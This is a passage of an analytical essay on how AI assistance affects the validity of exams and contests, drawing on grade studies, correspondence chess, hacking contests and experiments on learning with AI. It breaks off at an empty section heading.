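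Even when people use the same model, how much they gain from it may depend on more than the ability the exam is meant to test. Peh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Riedl and Weidmann, who measured how well people solved problems alone and with AI, and found that the ability to solve them with AI was a distinct trait from the ability to solve them alone. To the extent that the two abilities differ, an exam with AI will rank people differently from one without it.

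AI can also widen the gaps between students' scores. *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes an experiment in a graduate course on time series analysis, in which each of two cohorts could use AI in one of its two midterms. AI use was associated with higher scores only when students had prepared adequately. If the course is partly meant to reward preparation, AI made the ranking clearer in this case. But this may not last, because a better model could give unprepared students the right answers too.

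### What did examiners do about calculators?

Exam boards have dealt with powerful aids before. The College Board allowed calculators in its Advanced Placement Calculus exam in 1983, banned them a year later as unfair to students who didn't have one, and required them about a decade after that, according to Hack Education (2015). The SAT, the Board's American university admissions test, has permitted calculators since 1994. Pitsch (1990), in *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring ’94 Test*, reported that the Board approved this along with other changes, including mathematics questions for which students had to produce their own answers.

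Calculators can change what a question tests, as well as affect fairness. Asking for 347 × 28 tests arithmetic if students work by hand, but with a calculator it tests whether they can press the right buttons. Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, examined SAT questions that might become inappropriate for similar reasons. They also studied how optional calculators affect equating, the adjustment that makes scores from different versions of a test comparable.

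The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which measures what American pupils know, sorts its mathematics questions by how useful a calculator is for answering them. A calculator is no use for a "calculator-inactive" question, such as one that asks pupils to sketch the reflection of a triangle. Some pupils might use one for a "calculator-neutral" question, such as finding the next number in the series 3, 6, 12, 24, but they don't need it. They need one for a "calculator-active" question, such as working out what $750 will be worth after 13 years at 4.5% interest.

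Examiners could sort questions in the same way for AI, but they would find few written questions that a current model can't help with. Peh and colleagues point out that a calculator doesn't decide what to compute. The pupil with the $750 still has to know that interest compounds and set up the sum, so a calculator-active question can test understanding. A language model can read the question, set up the sum and work it out. By rewriting questions for calculators, exam boards could therefore still test much of what they wanted to, but doing the same for AI is much harder.

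### Help for some candidates and help for all

Examiners have also long given extra help to disabled candidates. A blind student given a printed chemistry paper will get a low mark, however much chemistry she knows. In Messick's terms, the print adds difficulty that is irrelevant to the construct. Software that reads the questions aloud removes this difficulty.

A common rule is that such help should raise the marks of people the barrier holds back and do little for anyone else. Suppose the software raises the blind student's mark from 40 to 70, while a sighted student who is equally good at chemistry gets 70 with or without it. Their marks now support the same conclusion about how well they know the subject. If the software also raised the sighted student's mark to 90, it would probably be helping with the chemistry as well as the reading.

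Some uses of AI satisfy this rule. A model could describe a diagram to the blind student, or explain an unfamiliar English word to a student who has recently immigrated. A model that answered the questions would break the rule because it would raise everybody's marks. Whether a tool is acceptable depends on what the exam is meant to measure. A translation tool removes a barrier in a chemistry exam, but it would do the candidate's work in an English exam.

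The rule isn't perfect, because some irrelevant barriers hold nearly everyone back. Most candidates in a rushed history exam would write better answers with another hour. If the examiners never meant to test speed, the extra hour makes the marks more valid even though it helps the whole class. The same might be true of a model that only corrects spelling. When an aid raises everyone's marks, examiners have good reason to find out what it did, but they shouldn't assume it did the work the exam was meant to test.

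### What has happened to real marks?

The largest of three recent studies of university grades, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found little change. The researchers used records from 2016 to 2025 on 138,386 students at a public university in the American Midwest. From syllabuses, they calculated how much of each course's grade in 2019 came from work students did out of the teacher's sight, such as essays and take-home exams. If students were letting ChatGPT do this work, grades should have risen most after its release in November 2022 in the courses where such work counted most.

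Grades rose by between 0.01 and 0.07 points more, on a four-point scale, in courses that relied entirely on such work than in courses that had none. The lower figure assumes that the pandemic's effects had worn off by 2023, and the higher one assumes that they persisted. Only the higher figure was statistically significant. The data rule out an average effect above 0.11 points, which is less than half the step from B− to B. The effect did not differ clearly between students who had started university with weak, middling or strong results.

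Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also checked whether grades still ranked students in much the same order. Before the pandemic, 100 extra points on the SAT went with 0.21 extra grade points within a course. After ChatGPT appeared, this link weakened by only 0.007 to 0.016 points more in the most exposed courses than in the least exposed, neither statistically significant. The data rule out a weakening of more than about a sixth, so this university doesn't seem to have seen anything like the loss in the reliability example. There, AI shrank the spread of ability to 30%, which would have weakened the link by 70%, or by about 40% if teachers had stretched the marks back to their old spread.

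That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that exams can safely allow AI. The study measured what happened when AI became available, whether or not teachers permitted it. Many courses kept supervised exams, and teachers may have marked the remaining coursework more strictly. SAT scores are also only a rough guide to who deserves a good grade in a subject like art history, and from 2021 students could apply without submitting them. The records end in 2025, and the models have become much stronger since then.

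The other two studies, which Zumel Dumlao and colleagues summarise, found clearer effects. Hausman and colleagues estimated from about 36,000 students at an Israeli university that AI raised average grades by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied mostly on take-home work. Grades rose most among students near the bottom quarter, so the spread narrowed and fewer students failed. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues note that these estimates lose statistical significance under stricter methods. At a public university in Texas, Chirikov found that grades rose by 0.12 points on a four-point scale, mostly because the share of A grades went up by 13 percentage points. The average effects are small in all three studies, but the studies differ on which students gained.

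Course grades combine many pieces of work, so they can hide what happens in a single exam. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (Brattli, Utne and Lynch, 2026) compared exams more directly in a sample of 1,066. Ansari reports that between 2.1% and 5.7% failed a home exam in which they could use AI, compared with 18.4% in a supervised exam.

These figures give a rough estimate of the AI floor for a whole exam. If 18.4% of the students lacked the required skill and 2.1% to 5.7% failed with AI, then between 69% and 89% of those who lacked it passed anyway. The true floor is probably lower, because students at home also have their notes, their friends and more time, and they weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of exam. But even with a floor of 0.5, half of the students who should fail would pass.

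Researchers need two marks for each student to see whether the order of the students changed, which failure rates don't show. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) analyses a class of 59 whose midterm results aroused suspicion. On the midterm, 54 students scored above 90, including 23 who got 100. On the final, the same students' marks ranged from 0 to 95 and were 47 points lower on average. The correlation between the two exams was 0.06, about what pairing the marks at random would produce.

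The students weren't allowed to use AI, and the marks alone can't prove that any of them did. An easy midterm followed by a hard final would also produce a large drop in the average, though the students' ranking would normally change less. Whatever the reason for the 23 perfect scores, the teacher couldn't use them to tell those students apart.

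## What happened in contests that let everyone use the machine?

Players of correspondence chess have openly used computers for decades, whereas universities have had only a few years to find out what AI does to exams. The players send each other moves by post or through a website and can take days or weeks over each one, so nobody could stop them consulting a chess program at home, and their governing body, the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), doesn't try to. Under its rules (ICCF, 2026), players must decide their own moves and, except in team events, may not ask another person for advice. But they may use engines (programs that analyse a position and recommend moves), databases of old games, and tablebases that give the correct result of every endgame with up to seven pieces. Since January 2026, organisers of any rated event have had to allow computers.

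Some of the best engines are free, so correspondence chess comes about as close to universal availability as any serious contest.

### From blunders to draws

Before strong engines, the best correspondence players won many games. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), the American player Jon Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of everyone else. Edwards won a North American tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. In the tenth world championship, which began in 1978, the players in the last five places drew only 21 of their 65 games, according to the results table in Belgian Chess History's *10th correspondence chess world championship*.

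Many of those games were decisive because somebody made a mistake. Edwards recently checked his old games with modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. According to an older article in the ICCF's magazine, blunders decided many games in the years before engines. So engines have made the chess better, which is enough for someone who only wants sound games to study.

For a while, people could also add a lot to what the engines did. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player, played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each with a computer beside him. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines may have narrowed the gap, though a few games are weak evidence.

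In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers, against rivals that included grandmasters who also had chess engines. Kasparov later attributed their success to how well they directed their machines. The tournament still ranked people by a skill, but not by how well they played chess unaided.

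Edwards describes doing something similar in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. He wanted to play a bishop move that engines rejected because it seemed to lose a piece. Edwards had written a book about a related sacrifice, and he made his engine analyze the position several moves later. It then found that he was winning, though it wouldn't have suggested the bishop move on its own.

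He thinks this changed in about 2021, when neural network engines took over. Wins quickly disappeared from the world championship finals.

| Final | Began | Games finished | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21st | 2005 | 105 | 72 | 69% |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 126 | 93% |
| 34th | 2024 | 54% of the total, by August 2026 | All of them | 100% |

### How Jon Edwards became world champion

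Most of the decisive games in the 32nd final involved one of the 17 players, who lost 13 times. The other 16 played 120 games among themselves, and only four had a winner.

Edwards and three others tied for first place, each with two wins and 14 draws. Edwards says one of his wins came from a clerical error. The tie-break gave more credit for beating opponents who did well in the rest of the tournament. One of the players Edwards beat finished on 8 points, while the corresponding players beaten by his three rivals finished on 7½, so he became world champion by 68.25 tie-break points to 68.

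Edwards (2023) explains in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* why winning had become so hard. He owned two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, but his opponents had powerful machines too. They had stopped playing second-rate openings, and if a game became tactical, their engines quickly found a safe route to a draw. His best hope was to keep the pawns locked and manoeuvre slowly, because engines were weaker at very long plans. He tried this against the Russian Sergey Osipov and found a plan he believed in, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules make a draw. He tried something else, and they drew after 119 moves.

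Edwards insists that the players still matter. He says the best ones never let the computer choose their moves, and he challenges doubters to prove that a laptop is enough. *Random Posts* (2025), by a chess blogger, describes a similar attempt, in which the blogger used an engine to draw two games against an international master. Two games are too few for a fair trial, but both writers could be right, since winning at this level may take great skill and drawing very little.

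If so, the results would hide the skill. Suppose a player is good enough to win three times as often as she loses, but draws 96% of her games, so she wins 3% and loses 1%. In a final of 16 games, which takes almost three years, the chance that she draws every game is 0.96¹⁶, or about 52%. She would then finish with the same score as someone who drew every game by copying an engine's moves.

The draws also undermined ICCF's rating system. ICCF used the Elo system, in which players gain points for doing better than their rating predicts and lose them for doing worse. When two players with equal ratings draw, neither rating changes because both did as predicted. In 2021 ICCF asked Mark Glickman, a statistician at Harvard, to design a replacement. In *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), Glickman reports that the top players draw about 95% of their games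 with each other and that weaker players draw far less often.

His model uses this difference. For two players of equal strength *θ*, and ignoring the advantage of moving first, the odds of a draw against a decisive result are

½ exp(*β*₀ + *β*₁*θ*).

Here *β*₀ sets how common draws are in general, and *β*₁ sets how much more common they become as players get stronger. If *β*₁ is positive, a draw is slight evidence that both players are good. ICCF adopted the system in 2023. But as draws become more common, each one provides less information about the players' strength, and no formula can separate players who draw every game against the same opponents.

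### Ten champions and a death

The next final, which began in November 2022, came close to that. Its 17 players included Alexander Dronov, a three-time champion. According to a Chess.com obituary, *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*, he was one of the few people who could still prove an engine wrong, and he had drawn six of his 16 games when he died in December 2023.

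Dronov's other ten opponents won by default. These were the only wins in the tournament, which ended in August 2025 with 126 draws (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten shared the world title. The six who had drawn with him finished half a point behind because they had completed their games with him sooner.

ICCF has since changed its rules so that, in cases like this one, an adjudicator judges the dead player's unfinished games. Adjudication would have been more sensible here, but it might well have left all 17 players tied.

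Three of the ten champions were Russian. Edwards had blamed the Russian team's poor result in an earlier international event on sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers. These three may have had better machines than their teammates, or a decent computer may now be enough for anyone to draw.

Gian-Maria Tani, the ICCF official who organises the championship, then couldn't find 17 qualified players who wanted to enter the 34th final, so it started with 15 in December 2024. In his next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), he wrote that 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

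### Can a new scoring system help?

Correspondence players have proposed several ways to separate stronger players from weaker ones again. The retired physicist Venceslav Rutar wants to score draws by the value of the pieces left on the board, counting a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one. A win earns 5 points and a loss none. If the players draw with equal material, they get 2 points each. Otherwise the player with more material gets 3 and the other gets 1, as when a player with a rook and two pawns draws against a rook and one pawn. ChessBase India's *Recap of Day 1* describes a match of faster games that used this system.

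In November 2025, thirteen strong players began a 78-game tournament to test the system as a tie-break. Nickel (2025) announced it in *Not all draws are the same*, where he wrote that around 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn. He wanted to find out whether the system could separate tied players and how it would change play. Some readers were doubtful. One pointed out that the player with less material often has the better position, and expected people to stop making sacrifices.

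Players can also set their engines to aim for the new score. The system may then produce a clear winner who contributed no more than before.

Marjan Šemrl's idea is to reward players for predicting their opponents' moves. According to ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* (2024), between moves 11 and 40 each player must send at least one further move along with the current one, in case the opponent replies as expected. The player scores a point each time the opponent makes the predicted reply, and if the game is drawn, whoever has more points wins the tie-break. In the first test tournament, all the games finished by June 2024 were draws, but the prediction points separated the players.

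Šemrl says the system has brought back the human factor. Before, a player could start the engine, walk the dog for a few hours and then copy out the move. Now he has his positions in his head again and is almost too excited to look at his opponents' replies. ICCF has made the system an optional first tie-break. An announcement in BdF's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (2025), the news page of the German correspondence federation, shows that organisers have used it in an ordinary open tournament.

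But any tie-break separates people, even drawing lots. If a player predicts well because both sides run the same engine, the points don't show much insight into the opponent. ICCF could check this by seeing whether the same people come out ahead across tournaments.

Organisers can also change the starting position. In the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), players discuss an ICCF tournament with preset openings like those used in contests between engines. One entrant says it is nice to play in an event where 99% of the games won't be draws. ICCF has also added a championship in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces at the start.

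### Why do people still enter?

Some players have left correspondence chess, as we would expect if a contest that no longer finds the best player were pointless. A former player on the forum thread *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (NNUE is a kind of neural network that engines use) compares the game to racing in water with jet engines strapped on and calling it swimming. Another user there says the number of active players in his own database fell from more than 10,000 in 2017 to fewer than 6,000, though he doesn't explain how he counted them.

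Tani's figures are more reliable, and they are mixed. Entries for the preliminary round of the world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, while entries for the semi-finals fell from 135 to 130. The tournaments where players earn titles had 1,023 entries in 2023, 1,086 in 2024 and 1,000 in 2025. They had 406 in the first half of 2026, about a fifth fewer than in the same months of 2025. In 2024, entries to the top five classes of these tournaments rose by 74.5% and entries to the bottom five fell by 29.6%. Tani couldn't explain this. If draws put people off, the opposite would be more likely, because the strongest players draw most.

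Many of those who stay in correspondence chess seem to want something other than a title. One blogger calls the ratings and titles meaningless, and plays to analyze a game while it is still going on and learn from it (*Correspondence Chess in the 2020s*, 2021). A player writing for Suffolk Chess wants to discover the truth about positions that interest him and refuses to simply send the computer's suggested moves.

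These are internal goods in MacIntyre's sense, and people who still do the analysis can get them even when they use engines. An engine may even help by showing a player where their own idea fails. Correspondence chess can therefore be worth playing even if it fails as a measurement. However, people who found it pointless have mostly stopped writing about it, and a player who only wants to understand a position doesn't strictly need an opponent. ICCF's officials are also testing new tie-breaks, so they clearly still want a ranking.

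### Hacking contests

In capture-the-flag contests, teams solve computer-security puzzles. Each puzzle hides a piece of text called a flag, and teams score by finding and submitting it. Students use these contests to learn, and employers and national teams use them to find talent.

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI affected these contests. The researchers, who run the competition programme of a student security society at the University of Warwick, read published tests of AI models, followed contests and online discussions in the 2025–26 season, interviewed three players and organisers, and drew on their own experience as competitors.

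Before one university contest for beginners, Macaulay and colleagues asked the organisers about their AI policy. The organisers replied that they didn't need one because language models weren't much help. Macaulay's team later built an AI agent as an experiment, and it solved twenty of the contest's puzzles in under ten minutes.

AI has changed harder contests as well. At Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of the 30 puzzles. One of the remaining three came with about eight gigabytes of data, more than the team's tools could take in. Another was a video game on a physical console, and the third required players to deal with the organisers in person. Macaulay and colleagues also list some kinds of puzzle that models couldn't solve as of mid-2026. They expect models to solve such puzzles within a season or two, because people publish the solutions and the next models learn from them.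 One reason they give for the models' failures is that models can't produce new mathematics, but the strongest ones now can.

Unlike correspondence chess players, hacking teams haven't all ended up with the same score. Two near-perfect chess players draw, but hacking teams can still differ in how fast they find flags, and a team that runs more agents at once may find them sooner. At least one team at a large European contest in October 2025 reportedly spent about $8,000 on model credits. Much the same teams may therefore finish at the top each time, but the rankings may increasingly measure their budgets and how well they set up their agents. An employer could easily miss this change because the scoreboard looks the same as it did in 2021.

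### What is a hacking contest for?

Players disagree about whether this is a problem, and Macaulay and colleagues distinguish two views. Instrumentalists think a contest is about getting the flags, so directing an AI model is a skill like any other and a faster model is no different from a faster computer. Traditionalists think a contest is about getting good at security by struggling with puzzles, and they regard a flag found by AI as counterfeit.

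The interviewees, who are given pseudonyms, don't fit neatly into the two camps. Elmer, who plays at national-team level, doesn't mind AI that explains a concept but thinks agents ruin the contest. He finds it very demotivating to open a puzzle and see that dozens of teams have already solved it. Jammy, who uses AI heavily, admits that he had meant to learn cryptography but didn't bother once he found that the model could do it all. Hani, who designs puzzles, compares a ban on AI to a ban on calculators, but worries that younger players are skipping the dull hours in which people come to understand the subject.

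According to Macaulay and colleagues, players can't settle whether to allow AI until the organisers say what the contest is for. If the organisers say nothing, players will use whatever scores the most points. The DiceCTF contest had no AI policy in 2026, and in practice anyone who wanted to do well had to use AI. By contrast, nobody calls AI use unfair in contests between autonomous AI systems. These contests also reward teams that spend more, but they openly treat spending as part of the competition.

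All three interviewees came back to the question of purpose. This is weak support, since three volunteers can't represent the whole community and one had seen an outline of the study beforehand. The translation of the Portuguese contract provides a better argument, because the same help was welcome or ruinous depending on why somebody had set the task.

Declaring a purpose won't end every dispute, though. Two organisers could agree that their contest exists to teach beginners and still disagree about whether AI helps them learn. The study reports that one newcomer got stuck on a puzzle, asked a model what kind of problem it was, and learned enough to continue. It also reports what Elmer saw at an event for younger players, where the organisers supplied a model that could explain ideas but not solve puzzles. Many teams tried to make it solve them anyway, failed, and lost interest in the contest.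 The study's authors disagree about which outcome matters more. To settle their own disagreement, the two organisers would need evidence about how beginners learn.

An organiser who announces that only flags count still has to decide whether a student team should have to compete against one that can spend $8,000.

### Contests that kept an informative ranking

Some contests have allowed powerful machines and still produced rankings that people could learn from. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. Every team used computers, because nobody could have done the task by hand. A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won in 2009 because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes before another team that did equally well on the final test.

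Netflix wanted better predictions, so help from a computer was never a problem. The ranking also reflected the entrants' skill, because they decided how to model people's tastes and the computers only carried out their ideas. The contest had no equivalent of a draw either, since a prediction can nearly always be made a little more accurate. But AI agents can now choose a method, write the code and improve it by themselves. If entrants in a similar contest today leave all this to an agent, the sponsor still gets its predictions, but an employer who recruits from the top of the table may learn only who ran the best agent.

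Motor racing depends much more on machinery and has lasted much longer. Even a very good Formula One driver has little chance of winning in a slow car, so the organisers give separate titles to the best driver and the best constructor. Each team also enters two cars of the same design. If one driver is regularly half a second a lap faster than a teammate, the car is unlikely to be the main reason.

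Comparing Formula One teammates works only because they still do the driving, whereas someone who copies a chess engine's moves adds nothing to the game. Formula One's governing body has protected the driver's role. For the 1994 season it banned several electronic aids, including anti-lock brakes and traction control, which stops the wheels from spinning when a driver accelerates too hard. Since 2021 it has also limited how much teams may spend.

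Formula One allows some machines and bans others. Its engineers can make the car as fast as the rules allow, but they can't automate too much of the driving. Engineers who want to automate the driving can enter the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League, which has raced driverless cars since 2024 and ranks the teams that program them.

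## Does it matter if AI is used only in preparation?

Correspondence chess players may consult an engine during the game. Chess officials forbid engines during face-to-face games, but nearly all serious players train with one at home. Anti-doping officials are much stricter about training. The World Anti-Doping Agency bans steroids and EPO at all times, and testers can visit an athlete at home months before a race.

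An exam board that keeps AI out of the exam hall could also restrict its use in preparation, as WADA does with steroids, or allow it, as chess does with engines. WADA bans steroids during training because the muscle they build outlasts the drug, but it bans many stimulants only in competition. A student who revises with a language model can bring into the hall only what she has learned or memorised. If the model taught her organic chemistry, she knows it just as she would if a tutor had taught her. So the chess approach usually fits AI better.

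Some people still worry that preparing with AI makes the result of an unaided test misleading. This can happen if a student asks a model to predict the essay questions, memorises its answers, and those questions come up. She is then like the pianist who already knows the sight-reading piece. Students did this with human tutors too, and examiners can make it harder by setting less predictable questions.

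A different worry is that students who practise with AI never acquire the skill. In that case a good exam will still show accurately how little they have learned, but their practice was a waste of time.

### Does practising with AI build the skill?

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand pupils took part, according to the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and the sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades. Some pupils practised with GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, some used a version that gave hints but not the answer, and the rest had no AI.

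Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in the exam, which everyone took unaided. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better in practice and largely avoided the loss in the exam, but kept little of their lead. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have overestimated how much both groups had learned compared with the pupils without AI.

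AI assistance can also reduce how much adults learn. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, and those with an AI assistant scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz afterwards. Yao notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) that developers who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug their code did far worse. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

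Those experiments were short, but in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months, after randomly choosing which of them got an AI drafting assistant. Independent lawyers marked the work without knowing who had the assistant. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the assistant raised draft quality by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90 days.

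Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* tested lawyers on a patent review without AI, after some of them had used an AI assistant for three months. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) showed no average gain, but more of them scored high and more scored low. David Autor told Fortune that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*).

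The result for juniors is much less certain than this warning suggests. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the study. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), 24 juniors did the unaided review, and only seven of them were in the control group. A simple comparison of 17 people with seven has a standard error of √(1/17 + 1/7), or about 0.45 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a gain among juniors as large as the one it found among seniors. Google also paid for the experiment and supplied the tool.

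Several studies have found that people learn more with AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with the law professor Daniel Schwarcz, describes a randomised trial in which students used AI to help them understand a set of legal materials. They later did better than other students at applying the rules without AI, which surprised the researchers. Yao cites a study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues. When the AI assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

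In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing cover letters with AI wrote better ones unaided a day later than people who had practised alone, despite putting in less effort. People who were only shown an AI-written example did about as well as those who had used the tool. Contractor and Reyes, who ran an experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont, attribute part of the benefit they found to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

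So the amount of effort can't be all that matters. A good cover letter shows a beginner what to aim for, and she can imitate it the next day. A finished solution to an algebra problem could teach her something too, but only if she works out why each step follows, and a pupil who just wants to finish the exercise has little reason to do that. With the hint-giving tutor, she had to work through the reasoning herself.

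### Can people lose a skill they already have?

Many credentials last for decades, so it also matters how using AI affects people who have already learned to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for bowel growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find these growths. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted procedures in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods.

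A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had 13 doctors perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of procedures before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last rate was no better than the first. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

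This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. The AI hardly helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have come to rely on it. A moderate decline in their performance would also fall within the trial's margin of error. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that beginners who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors.

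### Chess computers as training partners

Chess players have trained with machines for nearly fifty years. Shops in Western Europe began selling chess computers in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get them until about 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay to estimate how training with the machines affected people's play in tournaments, where computers weren't allowed.

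Western players had no systematic advantage before 1977. They gained one while only they had chess computers, and Soviet players caught up after 1989. On average, access to the computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points, which made a player rated 2,000 about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent who had no access. Yao describes this as 11 points a year, but it is a one-time difference. Training with a computer probably helped more than this, because Gaessler and Piezunka knew only where players lived, and many Western players presumably never used one.

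Other details suggest that the chess computers caused the improvement. Early chess computers were better opponents as Black, so people usually trained as White, and their play as White improved more than their play as Black. Only players weaker than the best machines of the time benefited. People with few tournaments nearby, and so few human partners to train with, benefited most.

Players with access to the machines did get worse at one thing, punishing an opponent's blunders. Computers don't lose concentration in the fourth hour as people do, so these players had less practice at noticing when an opponent's concentration had lapsed.

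Players who practiced against an early chess computer had to find their own replies to its moves. Players today can use a modern engine or language model in the same way, but it will also give them the reply if asked.

### What 10,419 programmers' practice records show

Yao distinguishes between complement and substitute modes of practising with AI. In complement mode, the AI explains, gives hints or checks, but the learner still does the work. In substitute mode, the AI does the exercise. Learners in either mode can hand in the same polished program.

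Yao looked for these modes outside the laboratory by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Nothing stops them using AI when they practise. Of these, 2,480 had also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Contestants must first get through qualifying rounds to reach those finals, where they normally work under supervision without AI.

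Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people submit their programs. People who write a program alone often get it wrong, find the bug and try again a few minutes later. A model's program may be right first time, and if it fails, the person who pasted it in may be slow to fix it. Yao combined three measures into an "AI-prompt signature": more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer retries within half an hour of a failure.

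Yao found that practice has moved towards this signature. Yao compared users who started competing after June 2021, when GitHub released an early version of its programming assistant Copilot, with users who had started between 2015 and 2018. After ChatGPT came out, the newer group's share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by 5.9 percentage points more than the older group's.

It isn't clear that AI caused this. The change didn't begin abruptly when either product appeared, and the gap between the groups was largest on fairly hard problems, where the AI of the time was least likely to be right on the first try. Newer users were also earlier in their careers, and their habits may have changed as they gained experience.

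Yao also found that users with a stronger signature improved more slowly, but only among those who hadn't reached the supervised finals. For each standard deviation of the signature, their Codeforces ratings rose by about 18 points less, when the average rise across all users was 300 points. Among finalists, the link was weak and not statistically significant. This difference between finalists and others was largest among people who had started after Copilot's release and absent among those who had started before 2019, as one would expect if AI were responsible. But the overall difference is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it almost disappears under the most pessimistic assumptions about users who stopped practising.

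Among ICPC finalists who had started after Copilot, those whose practice had shifted more towards the signature tended to be in teams that did better in the finals, without AI. For each standard deviation of the shift, their teams solved about 0.16 more problems, relative to the pattern among contestants who had started before 2019; the average was 4.8. This result is based on only 67 people, each of whom shared a score with two teammates, and the link among those 67 alone is just short of significant. The school olympiad showed a similar pattern, but it is too uncertain to add much.

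Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds remove people who let AI do their practice for them. The signature therefore marks finalists who use AI and learn from it, although on Codeforces as a whole it often marks people who aren't learning.

That would explain the contrast, but Yao presents it only as an interpretation. Finalists at universities also have coaches, teammates and carefully chosen problems, which might protect them from bad habits even if no one had screened them. The study is also observational, so people with a strong signature may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

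### Can an unaided test tell the two kinds of learner apart?

In the theory behind Yao's explanation, a learner's skill is a function *L*(*e*, *a*) of her effort *e* and her use of AI *a*. AI makes each hour of effort more productive, but *L*(0, *a*) = 0, so someone who makes no effort learns nothing, however much AI she uses.

Now suppose a supervised contest offers a medal worth 100 units to her. Proper practice takes effort equivalent to losing 20 units and gives her a 30% chance of winning, while without practice she has no chance. The expected net value of practice is 30 − 20 = 10 units, so she should do it. If she could use AI in the contest and do just as well without practising, she would avoid that effort. On this theory, a supervised contest both screens out people who haven't learned and gives people who expect it a reason to learn.

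Yao's data can't show whether the qualifying rounds changed how programmers practised or only sorted programmers who would have practised the same way regardless. If the rounds only sorted them, Yao argues, they made results a better signal of skill again without restoring the skill itself.

An unaided test also doesn't directly measure how somebody practised. Suppose Farah and Gus both hand in perfect programming homework all term. Farah had a model explain her mistakes, while Gus pasted in its answers. In a supervised exam, Farah gets 80 and Gus gets 30. Hana, who never used AI and never did the homework either, also gets 30. Ivan, who learned to program years ago and let a model do all his homework, gets 80. The exam shows who can program, which is all that contest organisers need to know.

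A teacher does need more than the exam, because it shows her what Gus has learned only when the course is over. Gus may not have known either, since his homework was perfect. A short unaided quiz every few weeks would show them both any gaps while there was still time to fix them. The teacher could then let students use AI for homework as they liked. Yao cites an MIT committee that suggested something similar in August 2026, allowing unrestricted AI on assignments in courses whose main assessment excludes it.

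This works less well with younger pupils. The Turkish pupils also took an unaided exam, and the plain chatbot still harmed their learning. For them, the choice of tool may matter more than the prospect of a test.

### When preparation takes over the contest

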